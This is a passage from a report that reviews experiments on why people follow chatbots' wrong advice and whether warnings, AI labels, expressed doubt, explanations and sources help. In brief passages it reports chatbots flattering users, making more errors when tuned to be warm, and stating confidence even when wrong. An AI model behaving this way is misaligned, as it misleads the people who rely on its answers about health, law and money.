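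The two effects could combine in the first section's invented example, which has 50 harmful answers in 1,000 and a follow rate of 40%. Ibrahim and colleagues report an average relative increase in errors of about 60%, which would raise the harmful answers from 50 to about 80. The follow rate would change according to the odds that Yazan and colleagues found for a warm chatbot.

| Invented example | Neutral | Warm wording only | Warm wording and more errors |
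|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers acted on | 20 | 29 | 46 |
| Good answers acted on | 380 | 535 | 518 |
| Good answers acted on for each harmful one | 19 | 19 | 11 |

The studies used different models and questions, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that keeping a friendly model accurate matters more than removing its emojis. Developers can also try to reduce the flattery itself. Stanford reports that telling a model to start its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

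A colder chatbot could also have drawbacks. People in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues often left out important symptoms, and users might tell a colder chatbot even less. They may also give up sooner, much as patients who expect little from therapy are more likely to drop out.

The evidence on whether human-like cues make people disclose more to a chatbot varies with the cue. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 people talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Those who designed a picture for it felt more rapport, and an exploratory analysis suggested that their conversations became more personal. But Brandt and Wang cite other studies in which human-like visuals made people disclose less in sensitive settings such as counselling. A health chatbot might therefore do better with kind words and no face, though their experiment did not test whether disclosing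 more led to better advice.

People in distress may have the most to lose whether a chatbot is warm or cold. Volpato and colleagues cite a study in which people with more severe social anxiety trusted AI because it seemed empathetic, so a cold chatbot might drive them away. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made more errors than the original models, and that the gap grew to 11.9 percentage points when a user's message expressed sadness.

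## Do warnings and disclosures reduce the harm?

Instead of changing a chatbot's manner, a company can tell people about its limits. The wrong answers stay as they are, so a notice prevents harm only if it changes what people do with them. Three kinds of notice would give a patient on warfarin quite different information:

| Message | Version for the warfarin patient | What the patient learns |
|---|---|---|
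| This is an AI | "You are talking to an AI, not a pharmacist" | What kind of adviser it is |
| This AI can make mistakes | "Some answers may be wrong" | Some answers are wrong, but not which |
| This AI tends to fail at this kind of question | "This chatbot often misses dangerous drug combinations" | This answer needs checking |

To avoid harm, the patient usually has to doubt the answer, check it and then decide differently:

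share of harmful answers stopped = share doubted × share of those checked × share of checks that find the error × share of found errors that change the decision

Suppose 60% of patients doubt the chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen, half of those check it, 80% of the checks reveal the error, and 90% of the patients who discover the error don't take the ibuprofen. Then about 22% of patients avoid the harm. If every patient doubted the answer, the figure would rise only to 36%, because half of them would still not check.

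People can also reject an answer they doubt without checking it, which prevents harm if the answer was wrong but loses the benefit if it was right. A notice that only makes people more doubtful therefore tends to make them follow all advice less often, while checking can help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Blanchard and colleagues divide the process in a similar way, into scepticism, verification and reliance. Nearly all of the 18 studies they compare measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism, so when a warning has no effect, researchers often can't tell which step failed. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are easy for organisations to adopt, but the evidence that they work is weak and mixed. Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising, though few studies have tested them.

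### Warnings that an AI can make mistakes

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's standard warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, after which they could change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

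Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. This is a weak test of whether warnings prevent harm, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was not clearly wrong. The students also gave the advice only half as much weight as people typically do in such experiments, so a warning had little influence to reduce.

The result is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the warning could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. The warning may also have made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059).

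A disclaimer did better on one of two tasks in an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars in which they had to estimate the number of beans or sweets. People answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad. About 100 people saw a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" after every piece of advice. Another 100 or so saw the advice alone, and the rest saw it in other formats.

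| Share who adopted advice that differed from their own answer | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, right advice | 66% | 71% |
| Logic questions, wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Jars, advice better than their own guess | 47% | 39% |
| Jars, advice no better than their own guess | 32% | 21% |

The figures for the jars count only people who moved all or nearly all the way to the AI's number. With the disclaimer, discrimination rose from 10 to 27 percentage points on the logic questions, but only from 15 to 18 points on the jars. On the jars, people mostly became more reluctant to adopt any advice.

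The tasks may have differed in how easily people could check the advice. The researchers asked participants not to use outside sources, so the only way to check an answer was to think again. Participants could find a bad argument by rereading a logic question, but they couldn't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. Bo and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of relying on the AI.

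Even the better result, a difference in the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed (p = 0.04), is tentative. It comes from roughly 170 answers in each group, and the researchers compared three designs on two tasks with several measures, so one difference could easily have reached statistical significance by chance. People who saw the disclaimer did not clearly give more correct answers.

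Each participant also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears whether or not anything is wrong. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would show 19 needless warnings for every useful one. But they cite a classroom study in which a simple disclaimer made students rely less on a chatbot's incorrect guidance.

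### Distrusting AI but believing the article

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fuller explanation works better than a one-line warning. In two experiments with a total of 1,223 US adults, most participants read a one-sided article, written largely by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics (the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone). They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the theory. A control group read an article with no misleading content.

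In the first experiment, some people saw ChatGPT's standard warning after the article. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and produce false claims. The passage lowered people's general trust in AI, while the standard warning had no clear effect on that trust. Neither message reduced the article's influence. The data were nearly six times as likely if the messages had no effect on that influence as if they had some effect.

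In the second experiment, the article contained invented experts and statistics, and the explanation was longer and described these tricks. It again lowered trust in AI and seemed to reduce the article's influence by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.071). A 77-word correction after the article had a clearer effect, reducing its influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and gave common criticisms of the theory. Agreement returned to roughly the control group's level only among people who read both the explanation and the correction.

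Blanchard and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people can become more sceptical of AI while remaining just as influenced by a particular falsehood. That describes the first experiment better than the second, where the explanation may have had a small effect and did not differ reliably from the correction. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports that brief explanations and reminders reduced the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations across several studies. An explanation may therefore help a little, although people may still act on a claim they find less credible.

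Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted the article often didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with it. The correction supplied some of that knowledge. They also suggest that people may have thought the warning didn't apply to them, because people tend to overrate their ability to spot false information. Jones and colleagues found a similar gap between attitude and behaviour. Many students who said they would not follow an assistant in real life had just accepted its answer.

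The experiments did not include an accurate AI article, so they can't show whether the explanation would also have made people reject good information. Corrections are also hard to provide for private advice, because someone has to know that the answer is wrong, and usually only the user has read it.

People may not check an answer even when checking is easy. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with invented citations, although lawyers can look up citations and have a professional duty to get them right. The database doesn't show how many lawyers did check, but these cases suggest that knowledge and opportunity are sometimes not enough to make people check.

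### Telling people that the adviser is an AI

Telling people that an adviser is an AI seems to do little to reduce the influence of misleading content. In both experiments by Spearing and colleagues, some people saw a misleading article under ChatGPT's name and others saw it under the name of an unknown human author. The article influenced both groups, with no reliable difference between them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, a reply also had about the same influence whether people thought a human or an AI had written it.

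When such labels do have an effect, they may make people doubt true information as well as false. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which an "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true. Reis and colleagues found that an AI label made people less willing to follow sound medical advice.

Most chatbot users probably already know they are talking to an AI. A label disclosing this matters more when they don't, for example when a customer service agent has a human name. Even then, users who learn from the label that the adviser is an AI may still think it is highly competent.

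### When disclosure makes people comply

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow bad advice. In its first experiment, which used 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh, one person in each pair advised the other on which of two lotteries to enter. In a separate test, 98% of people had preferred the first lottery, but most advisers could win a prize only if their partner chose the other. Some of these advisers had to tell their partner this in writing, while others had to keep it secret.

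The partner saw all the prizes and chose while the adviser watched. When advisers recommended the worse lottery, 53% of partners took it if they didn't know about the conflict, compared with 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. Yet partners who were told about the conflict trusted the advice less, rating it 2.86 out of 5, compared with 3.35 among those who weren't. Many felt uncomfortable refusing someone who had, in effect, asked them for a favour. The researchers call this the panhandler effect, after the awkwardness of saying no to someone who is begging.

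Two further experiments support this explanation:

| Took the worse lottery when the adviser recommended it | Adviser disclosed the conflict | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 81% | 53% (no disclosure) |
| Larger prizes | 82% | 36% (no disclosure) |
| Disclosure from someone else | 84% | 52% (the researchers disclosed it privately) |

In the third experiment, both groups knew about the conflict and trusted the advice about equally. People complied less when the researchers told them about it without the adviser's knowledge, but about half of them still took the worse lottery. A similar share had done so with no disclosure in the first experiment, though the comparison is rough because the lotteries differed slightly. Private disclosure may therefore have avoided the extra pressure without protecting people from the bad advice.

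Sah and colleagues found that the pressure was also weaker when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Chatbot users can normally do both, and they wouldn't feel guilty about denying the software a benefit. A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes also doesn't make following its advice seem like a favour. The effect is therefore probably small for most AI advice. In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, people who knew that a bank might profit from its chatbot's advice followed it about as often as people with a neutral chatbot.

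Companion chatbots might be different, because someone who feels close to one may not want to disappoint it. If such a chatbot recommends a product that earns its developer a commission, a notice from the chatbot itself ("I get a reward if you buy this") could work as an appeal to buy it. A separate on-screen notice would be closer to the private disclosure. The experiments described here did not test this.

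Disclosure may also affect the adviser. In the first experiment, some advisers won a prize because their partner had taken the worse lottery, and could then choose either lottery for themselves. Of those who had disclosed their conflict, 62% chose the better lottery, compared with 33% of those who had not. Sah and colleagues suggest that disclosure relieved the advisers' guilt. A company might similarly treat a disclaimer as an excuse not to make its AI's answers more accurate, though in the Air Canada case the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake.

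### Could reminders hurt people in distress?

Some laws require companion chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they are not talking to a human. Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study people's relationships with chatbots, argued in a February 2026 commentary that these reminders may not work and could do harm. In an interview in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo points to several studies in which people became strongly attached to a chatbot even though they knew it wasn't human.

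Campos-Castillo describes three ways that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could make things worse. People may confide more in something they think can't judge them, and sharing intimate details tends to strengthen attachment. A reminder may sadden someone who gets comfort from a chatbot and wishes it were real. A very isolated person may also find it painful to hear that their only companion can't be reached in this world, which she fears could increase the risk of suicidal thoughts.

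The evidence for the first concern is indirect. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* reports that human-like features sometimes make people disclose less to counselling chatbots, so a reminder that there is no human might make them disclose more. The evidence for the concern about suicide is much weaker. Campos-Castillo mentions news coverage of two teenagers who had regularly talked to chatbots and written about moving to another reality before they died. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or other problems caused both, and nothing in her account shows that a reminder contributed.

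There are also reasons to think reminders could help. Volpato and colleagues found that a chatbot's warm wording seemed to make it harder for regular users to remember that it was a machine. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that chatbots can create a false impression of human help, and that people with mental illness may not realise that a chatbot can't care for them in a crisis. Even people who know that a chatbot is software may make this mistake during an intense conversation.

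None of this evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned distressed users to see reminders or not. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, the two researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. A message that says the chatbot can't send help and includes a crisis line number would at least give the person something to do, unlike "I am not human."

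### What the law requires

A New York law that Higley describes requires companion chatbots to show a notice at least once every three hours stating that the chatbot isn't a person and "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a similar law in October 2025, with a narrower focus on minors.

The European Union's rules cover many more systems. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). The law firm Sidley says that companies providing chatbots and voice assistants must tell people they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Companies must also mark AI-generated content. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that they had until 2 December 2026 to do so for generative systems on the market before August.

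The experiments give little reason to expect that telling users their adviser is an AI will stop them from following wrong advice. The patient on warfarin would learn from such a notice that the pharmacist-like chatbot is an AI, but not that it often misses drug interactions. The EU rule would not require even this notice if the chatbot were obviously an AI. These notices may still serve other purposes well, since people have a reason to know whether they are confiding in a person or a machine, even if it doesn't change what they do.

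### Would limiting claims of competence do more?

Regulators can also act against companies that make an AI seem more competent than it is. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission launched Operation AI Comply against allegedly deceptive claims about AI. One of its targets was DoNotPay, which had marketed a chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer. Blanchard and colleagues report that, because the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim, it had to pay $193,000 under an order that became final in early 2025.

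A claim that a chatbot is as good as a lawyer can do harm before the chatbot gives any advice, because someone who believes it may use the chatbot for an eviction or a custody dispute instead of finding a lawyer. The claim may therefore increase how many people ask the chatbot for legal advice, as well as how often they follow it. A warning beside the answer appears after the person has decided whom to ask.

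Bo and colleagues found that the disclaimer reduced how often people followed wrong advice on the logic questions from 56% to 44%. As a rough estimate, this would cut the harm by 21%. If advertising led people to ask 27% more questions of the same kind, the harm would return to its original level. This was the disclaimer's best result, so in practice a smaller increase might be enough to cancel its benefit. The calculation does not show that advertising has this effect.

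Marketing may also counteract a warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that organisations that post a disclaimer often promote the same system as reliable or already vetted. Users may then assume that someone else has done the checking.

Experiments on claims of competence have had mixed results. Yin and colleagues found that people followed a model more when they saw a higher accuracy figure. Spearing and colleagues gave people a 169-word passage praising AI's knowledge and safeguards, but it raised neither their trust in AI nor the influence of a misleading article. The "AI nurse" label that Landrum and colleagues tested had no clear effect either. Precise claims about performance may influence people more than general praise. If so, regulators would do most good by requiring evidence for accuracy figures and for comparisons with professionals.

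Limiting claims would also leave in place the confidence people already have in AI. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, nobody said the AI was good at the task, yet people who could consult it almost stopped answering "I don't know". And fewer claims could put some people off using AI, including some who can't afford a lawyer and would have received useful advice.

Still, there is a case for acting against unsupported claims even if their effect is small. A general warning leaves each user to work out which answers are wrong, while a rule against unsupported claims requires the company to test its chatbot before calling it as good as a lawyer. The company is much better placed than users to find the errors, and its test results could show which legal questions the chatbot gets wrong.

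## Can users' trust be matched to what the system gets right?

A user who knew which of a chatbot's answers were wrong could ignore those and follow the rest. Trust calibration is how closely users' trust in a system matches its accuracy. Making people more suspicious improves calibration only if they trusted the system too much. Even then, they may lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by rejecting bad advice.

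In the first section's invented example, a system gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and users who think it is an expert follow 80% of each. A blunt measure, such as a general warning, might lower that to 60% of each. A discriminating measure might leave users following 80% of the right answers but only 50% of the wrong ones.

| Invented example | Right answers followed (of 950) | Wrong answers followed (of 50) | Right answers followed for each wrong one |
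|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 760 | 40 | 19 |
| Blunt measure | 570 | 30 | 19 |
| Discriminating measure | 760 | 25 | 30 |

The blunt measure makes users lose 190 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones, so it helps only if a wrong answer does far more harm than a right one does good. The discriminating measure lets them avoid 15 wrong answers without losing any right ones.

Users who know only that the system is right 95% of the time can't tell which answers to reject. To do that, they need to trust some answers less than others.

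### How well can people spot the errors?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which chatbot users don't normally see. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

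They then measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

AUC = Pr(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong answer)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the people reading their explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about errors, but very little of it reached those people.

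People also overestimated the models' accuracy. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only about 50% to 63% of the time. Participants had no way of knowing this, and might have overestimated the models less on ordinary questions.

### Putting the model's doubt into words

One remedy is for the chatbot to say when its confidence is low. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, another 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were less confident in the answer when the wording was less sure. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

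The researchers had varied the wording regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they later kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025) reported that models "can be trained to provide explanations" that help users in this way, but the study simulated this result by selecting responses rather than by training a model.

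In the multiple-choice part, people also answered each question themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their judgment of the model's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. They had only their own knowledge to fall back on, and it was weaker than the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

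An AI's expressions of doubt are more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For one group, half of the answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."). For another, the doubt was impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

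First-person doubt lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal wording had smaller effects that could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones:

| Final answer matched the AI's | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who never saw the AI | 78% | 35% |
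| AI that never expressed doubt | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83% | 52% |

The first row shows how often people would have given the AI's answer without its advice. An AI that never expressed doubt raised the share of people who gave its wrong answer by 32 percentage points over that baseline. When it expressed doubt in the first person, the increase was 13 points, and people accepted its right answers as often as they did when it expressed no doubt.

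This is surprising, because the researchers placed the doubts at random, so a doubt didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The doubts probably helped because people checked those answers more often. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Even so, people who worked without the AI did best overall, with 74.2% of their answers correct. Nearly all of them searched the internet, and they didn't see the AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

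Both experiments are now old by AI standards, and current models are wrong far less often. A newer and much larger experiment supports the finding that people notice stated confidence, but suggests that a small label has little effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high.

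On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence message at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence message at 3.62. The difference was about the same for right and wrong answers. The researchers had assigned the messages at random, so people took them at face value even when they were misleading. An accurate message might therefore help slightly, but an overconfident one would make wrong answers more believable. The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, so it can't show whether people would have acted differently.

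People may also misunderstand the message. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and so saw no need to check again. If many users think this, a confidence score could stop them from doing the checking that made expressed doubt useful in the medical experiment.

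### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers and often add links, both of which could in principle help users find mistakes. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links on 308 people, using factual questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Each person saw right and wrong answers from a fictional model called Theta, with an explanation, links to real web pages, both or neither.

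| Agreed with the AI | AI right | AI wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| With both | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

When the AI gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up from 68% to 77%.

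Explanations may persuade people partly by making a question feel settled. When the AI was right and gave no sources, 71% of people said they would probably ask a follow-up question after an answer without an explanation, but only 28% after an answer with one. Earlier studies found that explanations from simpler AI systems increased overreliance, and this result shows that the problem persists with language models.

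An explanation that contradicts itself can alert users to a wrong answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that implied about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not assign the inconsistencies at random, so those questions may also have differed in other ways. If newer models contradict themselves less, users will see this clue less often, and the remaining errors will be harder to spot.

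The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong and gave sources, people reached the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't, compared with 20% when it gave no sources. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Even they usually ended up with the wrong answer when the AI was wrong, although the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

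Real chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support what they say, or that don't exist. Even an unopened link can make an answer look well researched, and some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible. The good result therefore depends on the quality of the sources, and poor ones might increase overreliance. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, participants preferred to see the relevant excerpt from a source within the chat, so that they could compare it with the claim without opening another page.

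### Telling people where the system fails

A warning can help users without identifying each wrong answer if the system's errors are concentrated in certain topics. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 answers in the invented example are about drug combinations, and 30 of these are wrong, compared with 20 of the other 900. If a notice that the system often misses dangerous combinations leads people to follow only 40% of its answers about them, while they still follow 80% of the rest, they follow 28 wrong answers and 732 right ones. That is about 26 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 19 if they followed the same share of answers on every topic, even though they are no better at telling which drug answers are wrong.

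*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this idea before chatbots were common. Its 225 participants tried to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI described to them as 90% accurate. Each person judged 30 items, including 10 of types on which the AI did much worse. For those 10, some of the people with AI help also saw the AI's accuracy on that type of item.

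These descriptions could make people more accurate in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's errors on the items with a description, and they relied on it more for the other items, where it was usually right. In the invented example, if people followed 90% of the answers on other topics instead of 80%, they would follow 820 right answers and 30 wrong ones, compared with 760 and 40 without a notice.

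The descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, so trust can be better calibrated without being lower. They did not help on every task. Some of the AI's failures were obvious without a description, and some people couldn't supply the right answer even when they knew the AI was probably wrong. Each group had only 25 people per task, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

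The method may be harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The developer of a bird classifier can test it on every species, but people ask a chatbot about almost anything, and an update can change where it fails. Cabrera and colleagues also advise keeping descriptions few and short so that people don't start to ignore them. The method would probably work better for a chatbot with a narrow job, such as answering questions about medicines.

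### Making people think first

Other methods, called cognitive forcing functions, are meant to slow people down, for example by delaying the AI's suggestion or leaving out its direct recommendation. The best-known test is a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which found that such designs can reduce overreliance on an AI's wrong suggestions.

Bo and colleagues tested two newer designs alongside the disclaimer described in the previous section. One gave the reasoning without stating the answer. On the jar questions, for example, GPT-4o's advice stopped before the final calculation, so people had to do it themselves. On the logic questions, this design made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice, but they also tended to follow right advice less. The overall effect was closer to reducing reliance on all advice than to helping people tell right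 advice from wrong. People also took considerably longer to answer.

The other design highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability, using strong red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. It also seemed to reduce reliance on right and wrong advice alike, and it lowered people's opinion of the advice. This may be partly because a model can give a word a low probability when several synonyms would fit equally well, and can give a high probability to a word in a false sentence. A patient might find the false claim "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" more convincing if none of it were highlighted.

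People in this experiment answered 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46% after advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always sided with whichever was right, their own answer or the advice. They also tended to gain more confidence when they chose wrongly whether to follow the advice.

An AI can also prompt people to reflect instead of giving them an answer. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies behavioural science to public policy, tested this with 3,793 UK and US adults in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group got no AI help, one could consult a chatbot, one had to consult it, and one had to consult a version that prompted them to reflect. The questions tested common biases, such as letting money already spent affect a decision.

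In one question, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better room was free. Without AI, people who had already paid £300 or $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stick with the hotel than those who had paid a tenth of that. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap to 16 points when people had to consult it, but the reflective version did not reduce it significantly. In a question about choosing a route to the airport, the ordinary chatbot also reduced bias significantly more than the reflective one.

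These results do not show that reflection fails to protect people from bad advice, because the ordinary chatbot gave sound advice on both questions, and a version that withheld answers was bound to lose some of the benefit. A question about magazine subscriptions came closer to testing the effect of wrong advice. The ordinary chatbot correctly identified a pricing trick but then recommended the option the trick was meant to sell, and people who had to consult it were more affected by the trick than people without AI.

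Only 65% of the people assigned to the reflective chatbot finished the survey, compared with 70% of those assigned to the ordinary chatbot and 94% of those without AI. Most of the loss therefore probably came from having to use a chatbot at all. The people who stayed may have been more patient than those who left, which makes comparisons between the groups less reliable than in a normal randomised experiment. In real life, people who find a careful chatbot tiresome can switch to one that just gives them an answer.

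### Confident errors and the cost of checking

Methods that depend on a model's confidence can't catch the errors it makes with high confidence. An AUC of 0.75 means that if someone picks a right answer and a wrong one at random, the model will be more confident in the wrong one about a quarter of the time. Current models may do better than the ones Steyvers and colleagues tested, but as long as some errors come with high confidence, a chatbot that tells users when its confidence is low will still present those errors as reliable.

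If a system expresses doubt about some answers, users may conclude that an answer without a caveat must be safe, which could make its confident errors more harmful. The evidence is mixed. Cabrera and colleagues found that people relied on the AI more when an item had no description, which helped them because the AI was usually right on those items. In the 2024 medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt seemed to make people rely less on the answers without a caveat. They accepted 56% of the wrong answers that came without one, compared with 67% in the group that never saw any doubt. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them more careful in general. But that system expressed doubt on half of its answers, and a chatbot that does so rarely might not have the same effect.

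Checking also takes time. In the experiment with Theta, people who opened a source spent 2.1 minutes on a question, about a minute more than those who had sources but didn't open them. If 5% of answers are wrong and each check takes a minute, a user will spend an average of 20 minutes checking for each wrong answer they come across, and may not recognise it when they do. In the invented example, where 30% of the answers about drug combinations were wrong, they would spend only about three minutes for each one. Good calibration therefore saves effort, because people know which answers are worth checking.

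People seem to overestimate how much they check chatbots' answers, or at least they check less in experiments than in ordinary use. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, and about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while only 39 people said they never did. Yet most people who could open Theta's sources never did. In the same survey, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, but asking it for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

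### Do chatbots express doubt when they should?

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that publicly available models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. The models could state their confidence when asked, but on average 47% of the answers they then gave with confidence were wrong. These findings describe models from 2024 or earlier and shouldn't be applied to current ones. Counting how often a model's confident answers are right can still test whether its wording is honest.

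A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which these probabilities predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence did. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that asked people and four language models to predict how well they would do on trivia questions, sports predictions and a drawing game. Both tended to be overconfident, and the models' confidence did not seem to reflect their mistakes. If a chatbot tells a patient that it is 95% sure of its advice about ibuprofen, that number may be no more reliable than the advice.

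Models may sound sure partly because developers often train them on people's ratings of sample answers. Zhou and colleagues found that people who rated such answers marked down the ones that expressed uncertainty. Companies may also lose users if they make their models express more doubt. In the medical experiment, first-person doubt reduced people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, although it led them to more correct answers. A developer that judges its chatbot by user satisfaction could easily remove the wording that best protects users.

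Companies do have some reason to keep their chatbots from sounding overconfident. Warren and colleagues told people at the end whether the chatbot's answer had been right, and trust fell further after a wrong answer if the chatbot had seemed highly confident. Overconfidence can therefore damage a company's reputation, but only when users find out about the mistake, and people who ask for advice often never do.

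Chatbots can also claim expertise in less obvious ways than a job title, such as in the short passage of "thinking" that many now display before they answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss a bad habit and a difficult feeling with a chatbot. Before it answered, some of them saw a passage about its aims, such as offering expert guidance based on psychological studies. They described the chatbot as competent and trustworthy, while people who saw no thinking found it less engaging.

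The researchers used the same instructions to generate the suggestions in every version, so the passage about expertise was not a sign of better advice. It raised perceived competence without helping people judge whether the advice was right. Cox and colleagues did not test whether people then followed more bad advice. But a developer could remove such claims without making any answer less accurate, and use the space to show which part of the answer the user should check.
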